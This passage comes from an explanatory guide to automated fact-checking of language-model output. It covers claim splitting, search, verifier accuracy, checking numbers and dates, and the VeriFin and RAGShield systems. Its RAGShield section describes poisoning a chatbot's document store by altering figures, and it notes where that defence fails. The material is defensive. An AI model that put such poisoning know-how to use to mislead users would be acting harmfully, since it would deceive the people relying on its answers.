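A second model can expose some of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. A user can run this check without special access by asking another developer's chatbot the same question. Agreement doesn't prove that the answer is correct, because both models may have learned the same popular misconception from similar training text. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, but only outside evidence can show which.

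## How automated fact-checkers work and where they fail

An automated fact-checker splits a text into claims, searches outside the text for evidence on each one, and uses a language model, called the verifier, to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

Min and colleagues built FActScore, whose design later fact-checkers followed, because checking by hand was slow and expensive. Chatbot biographies contained 26 to 41 atomic facts on average, and paying people to check one biography against Wikipedia cost about $4. Two people checking the same text agreed on 88–96% of the facts. The automatic version uses one model to split the biography into atomic facts, retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and asks another model whether each fact is true or false.

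SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) searches Google instead. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes how SAFE's model writes a query for the claim, reads the results and refines the query until it has the top three results from each of five queries.

Most later systems use some version of the same six steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Typical failure |
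|---|---|---|---|
| Select | The whole text | Sentences that evidence could confirm or refute | The program drops a sentence that contains a claim |
| Split | "Keller's 2019 trial tested a walking programme, and it cut readmissions by 37%" | Several atomic claims, including "It cut readmissions by 37%" | A claim loses a condition or its link to another claim |
| Restore context | "It cut readmissions by 37%" | "The walking programme in Keller's 2019 trial cut readmissions by 37%" | The program fills in the wrong trial |
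| Search | The full claim | Search results or passages | The search finds nothing, or finds a different trial |
| Judge | The claim and the passages | "Supported", "contradicted" or "not enough evidence" | The verifier accepts a page that is only on the same subject |
| Combine | The verdicts | A verdict on the sentence, or a score for the text | One wrong verdict decides the result, or an average hides an error |

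### Which claims get checked

Metropolitansky and Larson compared several ways of extracting claims, using 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. People judged that 63% of the sentences contained a factual claim. SAFE's method extracted claims from nearly all of these sentences, but also from about 93% of the sentences that had no factual claim. VeriScore, which is designed to extract only checkable claims, extracted none from about a third of the sentences that had a factual claim. Missing a claim is the more serious failure because the claim never gets checked, while extracting an unnecessary one only adds a search.

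In a test by its developers, Claimify classified 92% of the sentences correctly. It also extracts no claim from a sentence that a reader couldn't interpret with confidence, even with the help of the surrounding text. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one.

Instructions for splitting a text into claims may not work on every kind of text. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that FActScore's instructions, which were written for biographies, often produce claims that no outside source could verify when used on other subjects.

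Extracting a claim can also remove context that affects the verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith argued for government regulation. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if a search finds that he opposes regulating AI or healthcare, the checker would mark the claim false.

To measure how often this happens, they checked each claim twice, once as extracted and once with all the missing context added. When they searched with Google, the two verdicts differed for 12.5% of SAFE's claims and 11.5% of Claimify's. In another 8–9% of cases, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. For example, the original sentence called Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, but the short version was "Miller has been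 described as an architect", which a page about a building architect called Miller would support.

Adding context can also cause errors, because any added detail can be wrong. If a program expands "it cut readmissions" to include Keller's name and the year, a wrong year can make the claim about readmissions fail the check. *DnDScore* (2024) has the verifier consider the context when it judges each small claim, which changed some verdicts.

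### When splitting does harm

Splitting a claim into smaller ones makes it easier to locate an error but doesn't reliably make the verdicts more accurate. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested this on claims from Wikipedia. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims, so guessing scores 50%. A strong verifier, MiniCheck, scored 80% on whole claims and 71–77% after splitting, depending on the method. A weaker one, AlignScore, scored 55% on whole claims and gained about two points from two of the three methods.

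Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Smaller claims are easier to judge, which helps a weak verifier, but each additional claim adds another chance of a bad search or a garbled extraction. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the stronger verifier, found that splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy, even though it left two to four times as many claims to judge.

Splitting claims has helped other systems. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites ProgramFC, which turns a complex claim into sub-questions, finds evidence for each one and combines the answers by program. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter and had people mark the passages relevant to each part. Splitting helped when the model received each part with its own passages, but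 did not help, and often did harm, when the model received the same articles after every part. Most automatic systems have no person to mark the passages, so they depend on a separate, accurate search for each part.

Some errors arise when a fact-checker splits an answer into separate claims and drops a condition. For example, "readmissions fell by 37% among patients who completed the walking programme" may become "readmissions fell by 37%". A page that mentions the figure will then seem to support the claim, even if readmissions did not fall across all the patients who started the programme. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) calls such evidence an "undercutter", because it supports the shortened claim until someone reads the context or the missing condition.

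A text can mislead even if every fragment of it is true and complete. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of Amy, whose partner Mike was violent towards her. She left him and later went out with John. A version that says she went out with John before the violence suggests that this provoked Mike, though each event happened.

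Zheng and colleagues made misleading versions of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A model listed the events in each summary, a program reordered them, and the model wrote a new text that followed the false order. FActScore distinguished these from the accurate summaries no better than guessing (AUROC 0.50). The same model, GPT-4o-mini, reached only 0.64 when it compared the whole text with the source. A method that checks both the events and their order scored over eight points higher than the other piece-by-piece methods.

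*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth. Several recent systems therefore keep more of the original text. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) extracts statements about things such as numbers, dates and people, but its checking agent also receives the section of the report they came from. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks a simple sentence as a whole and examines its parts separately only when the sentence links many things.

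### Searching again works better than reading more

Wang and colleagues compared four checkers, all using GPT-4o-mini. The number of searches comes from a collection of 380 long answers. The other two columns are averages over that collection and two sets of scientific answers.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Sentences that received a verdict | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94 | 96.4% | 53.5% |
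| VeriScore | 34 | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| FastFact | 5 | 44.1% | 59.1% |
| ElementCheck | 21 | 80.9% | 64.8% |

SAFE made by far the most searches but did little better than guessing. FastFact used few resources because it relies mostly on information from the model's training, but it left more than half the sentences without a verdict. ElementCheck did better than VeriScore mainly because it covers more sentences. On the sentences from the long answers that both covered, the two were about equally good at telling supported sentences from unsupported ones. With a larger model, Qwen3-235B, ElementCheck reached 70.4%.

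The team also varied the evidence. With the top ten results from one search, the verifier recognised 94.5% of the supported sentences but only 16% of the unsupported ones. The share of unsupported sentences it recognised fell to 11% with twenty results and to 9% with passages from the full pages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra text was mostly noise. A second search, aimed at the parts of the sentence that the first had left unresolved, raised the share of unsupported sentences recognised to 52%. It also led to more false alarms, as the verifier then recognised only 89% of the supported sentences.

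### Combining the verdicts

The simplest rule is that a sentence passes only if all its claims pass. This makes long sentences more likely to fail, even when they are true. If a verifier accepts each true claim 90% of the time, a sentence with four true claims passes only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

Hu and colleagues use a softer rule. Their verifier scores each claim in a sentence from 0 to 1, and the sentence passes if the harmonic mean of these scores is above 0.5. Low values pull a harmonic mean down strongly. If three claims score 0.9 and the fourth scores 0.1, the mean is 0.30 and the sentence fails. If the fourth scores 0.3, the mean is 0.60 and the sentence passes, even though one of its claims looks doubtful.

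A score for a whole text or model hides some of a checker's errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The best versions of FActScore came within two percentage points of the score that human checkers gave each chatbot. But a program can come fairly close without checking anything. People found support for 58% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies, and a program that tossed a coin for each fact would report about 50%. It would be only eight points off, yet useless for deciding whether any particular date was right. Min and colleagues therefore describe FActScore as a good way to rank models but an imperfect way to check single facts.

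### Checkers for long research reports

AI systems now write research reports with hundreds of claims, many of which combine findings from several technical papers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepFact-Eval, a checker for these reports. It reads the whole report to work out what a claim means, writes several search queries, and summarises the documents it finds. It then goes back to each document with follow-up questions about details the summary left out, and searches again if it still lacks enough evidence.

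They tested it on 621 claims from 15 reports. All the checkers in the table used GPT-4.1.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims it recognised | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 |

About 59% of the claims were supported, so a program that approved every claim would have been more accurate than SAFE. SAFE reads only short extracts from search results and tends to return "unsupported" when the extracts don't contain the claim. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, makes the opposite error: it accepts pages as support when they are only on the same topic. DeepFact-Eval scored even higher with GPT-5, at 87.2%. At $1.16 per claim, checking a report with 200 claims costs $232, or about $42 if the claims are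 checked in groups of ten.

Human experts working alone judged only 60.8% of test claims correctly. The researchers gave specialists with PhD-level training reports in their own fields and hid 143 test claims in them, 120 of which contained a planted error, such as a reversed cause or a dropped qualifier. After three rounds of reviewing the verdicts and evidence of increasingly capable checkers, the experts reached 90.9%. They adopted many correct suggestions and rarely gave up a right answer because of a checker's wrong verdict (2.8% of cases).

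This procedure also produced the benchmark's labels. Because the experts revised those labels after reading DeepFact-Eval's arguments, the benchmark may overstate its accuracy. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to a checker's style of reasoning. On two older collections labelled by other researchers, DeepFact-Eval agreed with the labels 84.6% and 82.0% of the time. The team attributes many of the disagreements to faulty or ambiguous labels.

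### How errors compound

A checker catches an error only if every step works. Suppose that it extracts 90% of the false claims, finds the relevant evidence for 85% of those, and judges 90% of those correctly. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the share of errors it catches is

> 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.69

So a chain of steps that each look reliable misses almost a third of the errors. Raising the weakest step, the search, from 85% to 95% would raise the total to 77%. The steps probably aren't fully independent, since an obscure claim may be hard both to search for and to judge. If the steps tend to fail on the same claims, the checker catches more than 69% of errors, but the ones it misses are concentrated in obscure details, where models are also most likely to guess.

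The calculation also assumes that the checker passes a claim when the search fails. If it instead flags every claim for which it finds nothing, it catches 82% of the errors with the same three success rates. But it also flags about 14% of the true claims only because the search failed.

False alarms matter because most claims in a typical answer are true. If a text contains 200 claims, 12 of them wrong, a checker that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the true claims will flag about 10 errors and 19 true claims.

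| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 9.6 | 2.4 | 12 |
| True claims | 18.8 | 169.2 | 188 |
| Total | 28.4 | 171.6 | 200 |

The checker flags about 28 of the 200 claims, of which about 10 are actual errors, and misses about 2 errors. Deleting every flagged claim would remove about twice as many true claims as false ones. It would be much better to look up the flagged claims, which means checking about 28 claims instead of 200. The claims that passed have an error rate of 1.4%, down from 6% before checking.

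Real checkers can raise many more false alarms. With GPT-5.1, ElementCheck caught 80% of the unsupported sentences in the long answers but also flagged 33% of the supported ones. At those rates, the same text would produce about 72 flags, and still only 10 would be on unsupported sentences.

### Why "no evidence found" does not mean "false"

A search can come back empty because the claim is false, nobody has written about it online, the page is behind a paywall, or the query was poor. Many checkers have only two verdicts and put all of these cases under "unsupported". Min and colleagues found this problem even with human checkers. One marked as unsupported the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia confirms this on the newspaper's page, but not on Arbore's.

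An empty search result is stronger evidence against a claim when the source would probably have mentioned the fact if it were true. PerplexityAI listed the 1934 film *Cleopatra* among Julia Faye's notable films, but Wikipedia's page on the film doesn't mention her and her own page doesn't mention the film. That is fairly good evidence against the claim, because such pages usually list the cast and the actor's main films. PerplexityAI also wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity. His page doesn't mention this, but an encyclopedia may well leave out donations.

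Sometimes the evidence needed to check a claim does not exist yet. Akhter and colleagues used only news articles from within two days of each event, as a checker working at the time would have had to. On that evidence, people could neither confirm nor refute 34% of the individual claims. They also found that when the verdict on a whole claim depends on verdicts on its parts, wrongly marking a part "true" or "false" harms the overall verdict more than marking it "unverified". A checker therefore needs "unverified" as a third verdict, and a reader who sees "unsupported" should find out whether the checker found contrary evidence or no evidence.

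### When the evidence itself is unreliable

FActScore assumes that its source does not contradict itself, which is roughly true of Wikipedia biographies but not of the open web. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) examined answers to 198 questions about cryptocurrencies, where figures change by the hour. At most 5.5% of the claims in any model's answers had no basis in the material the model had retrieved. Yet 4.5–17% of the answers, depending on the model, used outdated or undated information, and 6–10% failed to deal with a conflict between sources. One answer gave a token's record price as $0.195 when another source put it at $0.1812, and a checker that only looks for a page containing the figure would pass that answer.

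To check a fact that changes over time, a fact-checker needs both the date the claim refers to and the date of the evidence. "The company has 400 employees" may have been true when a page was written but false by the time the model repeated it, and a checker that relies on that page can wrongly accept the claim. A checker can also reject a correct new figure because most pages still show the old one.

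Agreement between web pages is weak evidence if they copied one another. Suppose a source gets a certain kind of date wrong 10% of the time. Three sources that each looked up the date independently would all be wrong only 0.1% of the time, but three pages that copied it from a single source would all be wrong 10% of the time. A program that only counts matching pages treats these cases alike. Shared wording, misspellings or citations suggest copying, and the remedy is to follow the citations back to whoever first recorded the fact.

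Fact-checking can become circular when a checker relies on pages written by language models. A model invents a date, someone publishes the answer, and a checker later finds the page and marks the date as supported. The page may even come from a different answer, since different models can make the same mistake. Pages that predate chatbots can't have copied from them, so they are useful for checking older facts. For recent facts, it is better to check whether the page names a record, document or witness that exists independently of it.

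### What a second model adds

Many systems use a language model to judge another model's output, and often both come from the same developer. Without outside evidence, such a judge can be far too lenient. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT check the claims in biographies it had written without giving it sources, it accepted 90% of them, while people found support for 58%. When given Wikipedia passages, it accepted 65%.

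The benefit of a second judge depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. If two judges each miss 20% of errors independently, both will miss only 4%. If they miss the same errors, the second catches nothing new. Models from the same family probably share much of their training data, so they are likely to fall somewhere in between. A second judge can also increase false alarms. If each judge independently flags 10% of true claims, and one flag is enough, the combined false alarm rate is 19%.

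Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues built three checking agents on models from the same developer, OpenAI (two on GPT-4.1 and one on GPT-5), and had each agent review another's verdicts and evidence. The verdicts were more accurate after review in every pairing, and it made little difference whether the stronger agent reviewed the weaker one or the reverse. The team concludes that the reviewers were limited more by the available evidence than by their skill at judging it. A second model from the same family can therefore be useful if it runs its own search, but much less so if it only rereads the first model's answer. The experiment did not include a reviewer from another developer, so it doesn't show how much more one would add.

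Judges are also less reliable on broad questions of quality than on single claims. Eswaran and colleagues had a model and human experts score the same answers for qualities such as consistency and up-to-date information. The model's agreement with the experts was fair to moderate, at 0.35–0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Eswaran and colleagues also cite earlier findings that model judges tend to favour longer answers and their own output.

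## Checking numbers and dates

Checking a figure such as "15.6%" also means checking what it measures, for whom and when, since any of those details can be wrong while the number is right.

### The parts of a numerical claim

Apple's income tax expense in its 2025 fiscal year was 15.6% of its income before taxes. This figure comes from Apple's income statement, which *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) reproduces as an example. The statement lists a tax expense of $20,719 million and income before taxes of $132,729 million. A writer can get any of the seven parts of the claim in the first sentence wrong.

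| Part | In the Apple claim | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 15.6 | 16.5 |
| Unit | Percent | Percentage points |
| What is counted | Tax expense as a share of income before taxes | Tax expense as a share of revenue |
| Population | Apple and its subsidiaries | The parent company alone |
| Period | Fiscal year 2025 | Calendar year 2025 |
| Place | Worldwide | The United States |
| Basis | Computed from two reported amounts | A forecast |

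A figure can change a great deal depending on what is counted. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) quotes a speaker who put unemployment in Ohio at 7.2%, or over 10% counting people who had stopped looking for work. Both figures may be right, so finding 7.2% in an official table would not refute the higher one.

What a checker should look for depends on whether a figure was counted, estimated or computed. A count should be supported by a record, and an estimate from a survey should have a margin of error. A computed figure can be recomputed from its inputs. Apple's 15.6% tax rate, for example, is computed from the tax expense in its accounts, which can differ from the tax it paid that year.

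A check can then go through the parts in order:

1. Write the claim out in full, taking any missing parts from the surrounding text.
2. Find the document in which the figure first appeared.
3. Choose the row, column and unit that match the claim.
4. Read the value there, or compute it.
5. Compare it with the claim, allowing only for rounding.

A checker should choose the row before looking for the number, because many wrong numbers in AI-written papers are real values from the wrong place.

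The next table applies the procedure to three wrong versions of the Apple claim.

| Wrong version | What the accounts show | Wrong part |
|---|---|---|
| Tax was 15.6% of income before taxes in fiscal 2024 | 29,749 ÷ 123,485 = 24.1% | Period |
| The rate fell by 8.5% between 2024 and 2025 | 24.1% − 15.6% = 8.5 percentage points, a fall of 35% | Unit |
| Tax was 15.6% of revenue in fiscal 2025 | 20,719 ÷ 416,161 = 5.0% | What is counted |

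A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages. Leaving out the word "point" makes the fall in Apple's tax rate look about a quarter of its real size. The claim about revenue is wrong because it should refer to income before taxes, which is only the part of revenue left after other expenses.

Adding up a column can also reveal a sign error. Apple's operating income was $133,050 million in 2025, and the line for other income or expense is 321. The 321 must be subtracted to get the reported total of 132,729, so it was an expense. In 2024, the 269 on that line must be added, so it was income.

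### How much rounding to allow

Hall and colleagues let an answer differ from the correct value by up to half a unit in the last digit the company reports. That is $0.5 million for amounts in whole millions and 0.05 percentage points for percentages with one decimal place.

Requiring a number to match every digit of its source is too strict for ordinary prose. Apple's operating expenses in 2025 were $62,151 million, and "$62.2 billion" is a fair way to write that, although it is $49 million too high. A reader can instead check whether the source's figure rounds to the number in the claim. "$62.2 billion" covers values from $62.15 billion to $62.25 billion, so it is correct here, while "$62.3 billion" is wrong.

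A claim that a figure is above or below a limit should be true of the unrounded figure. A film that took $24.9 million made about $25 million, but it did not make more than $25 million. Rounding before a calculation can also cause errors. The difference between two percentages, each rounded to one decimal place, can be off by up to 0.1 percentage points, so it is better to subtract first.

Dates should be shortened, not rounded. December 1879 becomes 1879, even though it is closer to 1880.

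### Which date, and in which calendar

The date of an event often differs from the publication date of a report about it. In the invented sentence about M. Keller's walking trial, 2019 is the year the report appeared, and the trial may have ended two years earlier. Similarly, official unemployment figures for February come out in March.

A correct date can also be part of a false claim. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) gives the example of a claim that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, broke election rules by addressing a rally in Howrah on 6 April 2021. The rally took place that day, but the rules banned campaigning only in the 48 hours before a vote, and that part of Howrah voted on 10 April. To refute the claim, a checker needed the date of the vote as well as the date of the rally.

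The example is dated 7 April, but the fact-checker's text describes the 10 April vote in the past tense. The fact-checker must have finished the text later, so 7 April is probably the date of the claim.

Statements in the present tense go out of date, so a checker has to add a tax year to "The standard deduction is $15,000". The deduction also depends on the type of taxpayer, so the checker has to add that too. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) lists when several US government figures change. The IRS, the US tax authority, announces new amounts in October or November, and they take effect on 1 January. Poverty guidelines come out in January or February. Patil's software flags a figure that changes at any other time. This is useful, but the software could also flag a correct figure if a new law changed it in July.

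Statistical offices revise their figures, so the latest table is usually the best evidence of what happened. But to judge whether someone had good grounds for a statement, a checker needs the figures that were available when the statement was made.

The meaning of a date also depends on the calendar and format a source uses. Apple's 2025 fiscal year ended in September 2025, so October to December 2025 belong to its fiscal 2026. Older dates may follow the Julian calendar. George Washington was born on 11 February 1731 by the calendar then used in Virginia and on 22 February 1732 by the modern one, so two sources can give different days and years for his birth and both be correct. The date "04/06/2021" means 6 April in the United States but 4 June in Britain.

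### How well machines check real numerical claims

QuanTemp++, a collection by V, Prabhu and Anand, contains about 15,000 claims with numbers or dates that professional fact-checkers had judged true, false or conflicting (partly true and partly false). It also has 165,700 pieces of evidence from the web. To make the test realistic, the team removed fact-checkers' own websites and anything published after the claim.

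The main score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each verdict, given here on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 combines how often the program is right when it gives a verdict with the share of that verdict's cases it finds. A program that always answered "false" would be right 57% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 24.

The team compared searching for the whole claim with searching for smaller questions or statements derived from it. They then used a fine-tuned classifier to produce the verdict.

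| Source of the search queries | Relevant evidence in the top ten results | Macro-F1 | F1 for "conflicting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole claim | 32% | 55.3 | 31 |
| Sub-questions (ClaimDecomp) | 32% | 56.5 | 36 |
| Sub-claims (ProgramFC) | 31% | 56.6 | 37 |
| A small model trained to write queries | 31% | 57.3 | 37 |
| The fact-checker's finished article | 54% | 58.9 | 50 |

Splitting the claim barely changed how much relevant evidence the search found, and raised macro-F1 by one or two points. Most of the gain came from conflicting claims, where one part is true and another false. Overall accuracy did not improve. It was 66.5% with the whole claim and 64.6–66.3% with the three splitting methods that a real checker could use.

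Queries based on the fact-checker's article found far more evidence, but that article exists only after the claim has been checked. Even when the classifier received the article itself, its macro-F1 was only 62.9. V and colleagues conclude that finding evidence is only part of the problem, because models also struggle to interpret the ranges, thresholds and other numbers in it.

CheckThat!, an annual fact-checking contest, used similar claims in 2025. According to V and colleagues' overview, 13 teams took part, and one called LIS had the best results in all three languages, with macro-F1 scores of 59.54 in English, 50.34 in Spanish and 96.15 in Arabic. The Arabic claims were easier partly because none was labelled "conflicting".

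Validation scores can be very misleading. In *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025*, Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and reported a macro-F1 of 0.945 on the validation set, the claims used to compare versions before the final test. The model scored only 0.42 on the test set. They suspect it had learned patterns peculiar to the validation data. The 0.945 also looks wrong, because macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts (0.899, 0.930 and 0.823), which is 0.884.

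The task changed in the 2026 contest. Entrants now receive several pieces of reasoning about each claim, written by a language model and each with its own verdict (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026, *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*). Their systems have to rank the reasoning and choose a final verdict. This tests whether a system can recognise good reasoning about a number as well as reach the right answer.

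Sinha and Shrestha (2026) found, in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, that splitting claims into parts made their results worse. Their best system, based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had a macro-F1 of 58.98 on English claims, which fell to 55.79 when they added splitting. The best system's scores for the three verdicts average 57.98, though, so the loss may be two points rather than three. A likely reason for the loss is that in training they gave each part the verdict of the whole claim. A false claim often has true parts, so this would teach the model to reject true statements. The F1 score for true claims did fall, from 72 to 65.

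Splitting therefore has mixed results for numerical claims, as it does for others, and seems to help most when a claim is partly true.

### What altered numbers do to a model

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) tested whether models notice when a number in a claim no longer matches the evidence. In one example, the evidence gives US unemployment in February 2020 as 3.5%, but the altered claim gives it as "six percent". Qwen3 8B, a small open model, still labelled the claim true.

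They took claims from QuanTemp, the collection behind QuanTemp++, and altered them in six ways. They always gave the models the right evidence, so poor search results could not have caused any errors. The table shows how often each model recognised that a true claim had become false. The last column is for Qwen3 8B after further training on original and altered claims.

| Alteration | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B, retrained |
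|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value, with words for digits or the reverse | 86.1% | 86.1% | 69.6% | 96.3% |
| "About" and a wrong value | 92.7% | 92.0% | 85.1% | 95.7% |
| Wrong range | 93.4% | 92.4% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| Random number of the same length | 90.1% | 92.1% | 87.0% | 99.5% |
| Inverted value | 39.2% | 53.9% | 27.3% | 98.1% |
| Digits replaced by "#" | 17.0% | 19.6% | 8.9% | 100% |
| All alterations | 74.0% | 73.9% | 62.8% | 97.7% |

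The overall scores make the larger models look weaker than they are, because the researchers chose to mark incomplete claims as false, such as a claim that unemployment fell to "###". Without those claims, GPT-5.4 Pro would score about 87%. The retrained model would still lead by about ten points, though both larger models now have successors that may do better.

The type of further training matters a great deal. When Aarnes and Setty trained Qwen3 8B only on unaltered claims, it recognised fewer than 9% of the altered ones. It had apparently learned to approve claims that resembled the true ones it had seen. Training on altered claims helped most with small changes, where the wrong value was within 25% of the right one. This suggests the model had learned to compare quantities, not just to spot odd-looking text.

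But the improvement did not carry over to changes in the evidence. The researchers used VitaminC, which pairs each claim with versions of a Wikipedia sentence from before and after an edit. In 5,227 pairs, the versions differ only by a number, and one supports the claim while the other refutes it. The original Qwen3 8B judged both versions correctly in 84% of these pairs, while the retrained model did so in only 54%. It accepted "$24.9 million" as evidence that a film had made "more than $25 million", apparently because the amounts were close.

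Telling the model to compare the value with the threshold recovered only about half of the loss. Training it on both collections worked much better and gave about 98% accuracy on each. Retraining can therefore fix the kinds of error that the training examples cover, but a good score on one kind is weak evidence of accuracy on the others.

Even the original version of the unemployment claim shows how easy it is to check only the value. It states that the rate "fell to 3.5%" in February 2020, and the researchers label it true. The evidence they quote gives the rate as 3.5% but describes it as unchanged from January, so it doesn't support the word "fell".

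### Why ordinary code should do the comparing

A language model evaluates a number as part of a text, and two texts can be almost identical except for the number. Patil measured the similarity of such texts with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a passage is about. Many search systems compare embeddings to find relevant passages, and some security tools use them to detect tampering. When Patil raised a tax deduction in a passage from $22,500 to $72,500, the similarity between the two versions was 0.9998, where 1 means that their embeddings point in the same direction.

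Across 174 such pairs and two embedding models, the size of the change in dollars made almost no difference. Patil detected none of the changes at two of the three thresholds he tried. Patil also offers a proof that this must happen, but it assumes that changing a number doesn't affect how the model represents the surrounding words. That isn't true of these models, so the measurements are better evidence than the proof.

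Once an ordinary program has the values, it can subtract one from another, convert units, count the days between two dates and add up a column without error, and it will get the same result every time. But it can't easily work out from a sentence which values to compare, so it makes sense to have a language model interpret the claim and code do the arithmetic.

### VeriFin: settle the calculation before looking at the answer

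VeriFin divides the work in this way for questions about company accounts. US companies file their accounts with machine-readable labels in a format called XBRL, which records what each amount is, which period it covers and its unit. Suppose a language model has answered the question "What were Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025?" VeriFin checks the answer in four steps:

1. A language model reads the question and proposes the metric, period, unit, operands (the amounts that go into the calculation) and formula. Here the operands are research and development, and selling, general and administrative expenses.
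2. A program looks for each operand among the labelled amounts. The label, the period and the unit must all match, and the value comes from the filing.
3. The program accepts the formula only if it has a source other than the answer, such as the question itself, the totals declared in the filing or a list of standard definitions.
4. Z3, a program that determines whether a set of equations and inequalities can all be true together, compares the result with the answer.

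For Apple, the calculation is

> 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151 (millions of dollars)

An answer of 34,550 would fail, because it covers only research and development. If VeriFin can't establish an operand or a formula, it abstains.

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six models to 600 questions about the accounts of 28 US companies, and to smaller sets of questions from two existing collections. None of the accepted answers that could be marked was wrong. For the 600 answers from Qwen3-30B, a language model acting as judge accepted 166 right answers and 87 wrong ones, while VeriFin accepted 304 right and none wrong.

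VeriFin's drawback is that it rejects many correct answers, including 63 of Qwen3-30B's. On GPT-5.5's answers to 403 questions from the TAT-DQA collection, it accepted 282 correct answers, rejected 28 correct ones and abstained on 80 questions. The judge accepted nearly every answer, including 31 wrong ones.

Some of these tests favour VeriFin. The 600 questions come from totals that companies declare in their filings, which are also one of VeriFin's sources for formulas. Of the 59 metrics in VeriFin's list of definitions, 19 are specific to FinanceBench, the other existing collection. Some of the results also rest on few cases. For two of the six models, VeriFin accepted only ten FinanceBench answers each, and ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 69%.

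VeriFin's false rejections mostly show how hard the interpretation is. In one case, its arithmetic was right, but it compared a correct answer for fiscal 2025 with figures for fiscal 2026. In another, its arithmetic was also right, but it mistook the value of property after depreciation for the value before it and subtracted depreciation again.

### RAGShield: compare the figure with a registry

RAGShield is designed to protect chatbots that answer questions from a store of government documents. It looks for figures changed by someone with access to the store. It reduces each numerical claim to four parts: entity, attribute, value and unit. "The standard deduction for single filers is $15,000" becomes ("standard deduction", "single filer", 15,000, US dollars). It then looks up the entity, attribute and unit in a registry built from other passages. If three of those passages give $15,000 and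 a new document gives $15,500, RAGShield blocks the new document.

Patil built a registry from 2,742 passages in five IRS publications and made 430 altered versions of the figures in them, some changed by only a dollar. RAGShield caught all 430, while a method that compared embeddings missed 82%.

The test was easier than real use because Patil altered only figures that appeared in at least two passages, and a figure that appears once can't be compared with anything. The test for false alarms used 100 general passages with no government figures, so it doesn't show how often RAGShield would block a correct document about taxes.

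RAGShield also has to recognise a number before it can compare it. It missed amounts in words, such as "fifteen thousand five hundred dollars", and indirect ones, such as "103.3% of the prior year amount". If more than half of the passages contain the same wrong figure, the registry will treat that figure as correct.

### A correct sum of the wrong operands

Suppose a model adds Apple's research spending for 2024 to its selling and administrative expenses for 2025:

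> 31,370 + 27,601 = 58,971

A program that only repeats the addition will confirm the total, even though the total doesn't correspond to any actual year. VeriFin would catch this error because it looks up both amounts for 2025 itself. But it relies on a language model to interpret the question. If that model misinterprets the question in the same way as the model that wrote the answer, VeriFin's calculation would match the wrong answer.

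Both systems also need a reliable table to check against, and most claims have none. No registry would contain the 37% fall in readmissions in the Keller sentence, so a reader would have to work it out from the paper. Suppose the paper reports 60 readmissions among 200 patients without the walking programme and 38 among 200 with it. The rates are 30% and 19%, a fall of 11 percentage points, or 37%. The reader can check this arithmetic with a calculator, but still has to find out whether 60 and 38 count readmissions or patients, since the same person may have gone back to hospital twice.

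## Checking that a cited source exists

A reference follows a fixed pattern of authors, year, title, journal or conference, page numbers and often an identifier. A language model can fill in each part with something plausible, whether or not the work exists. But a reference is also one of the easiest details to check, because these parts can be searched in public registries that list most academic publications. Crossref holds the details that publishers register for their articles, and OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are free indexes that also cover many other works. Many entries include a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the publication's own page. A look-up can show that a work exists, but checking whether it supports the claim requires reading it.

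### What invented references look like

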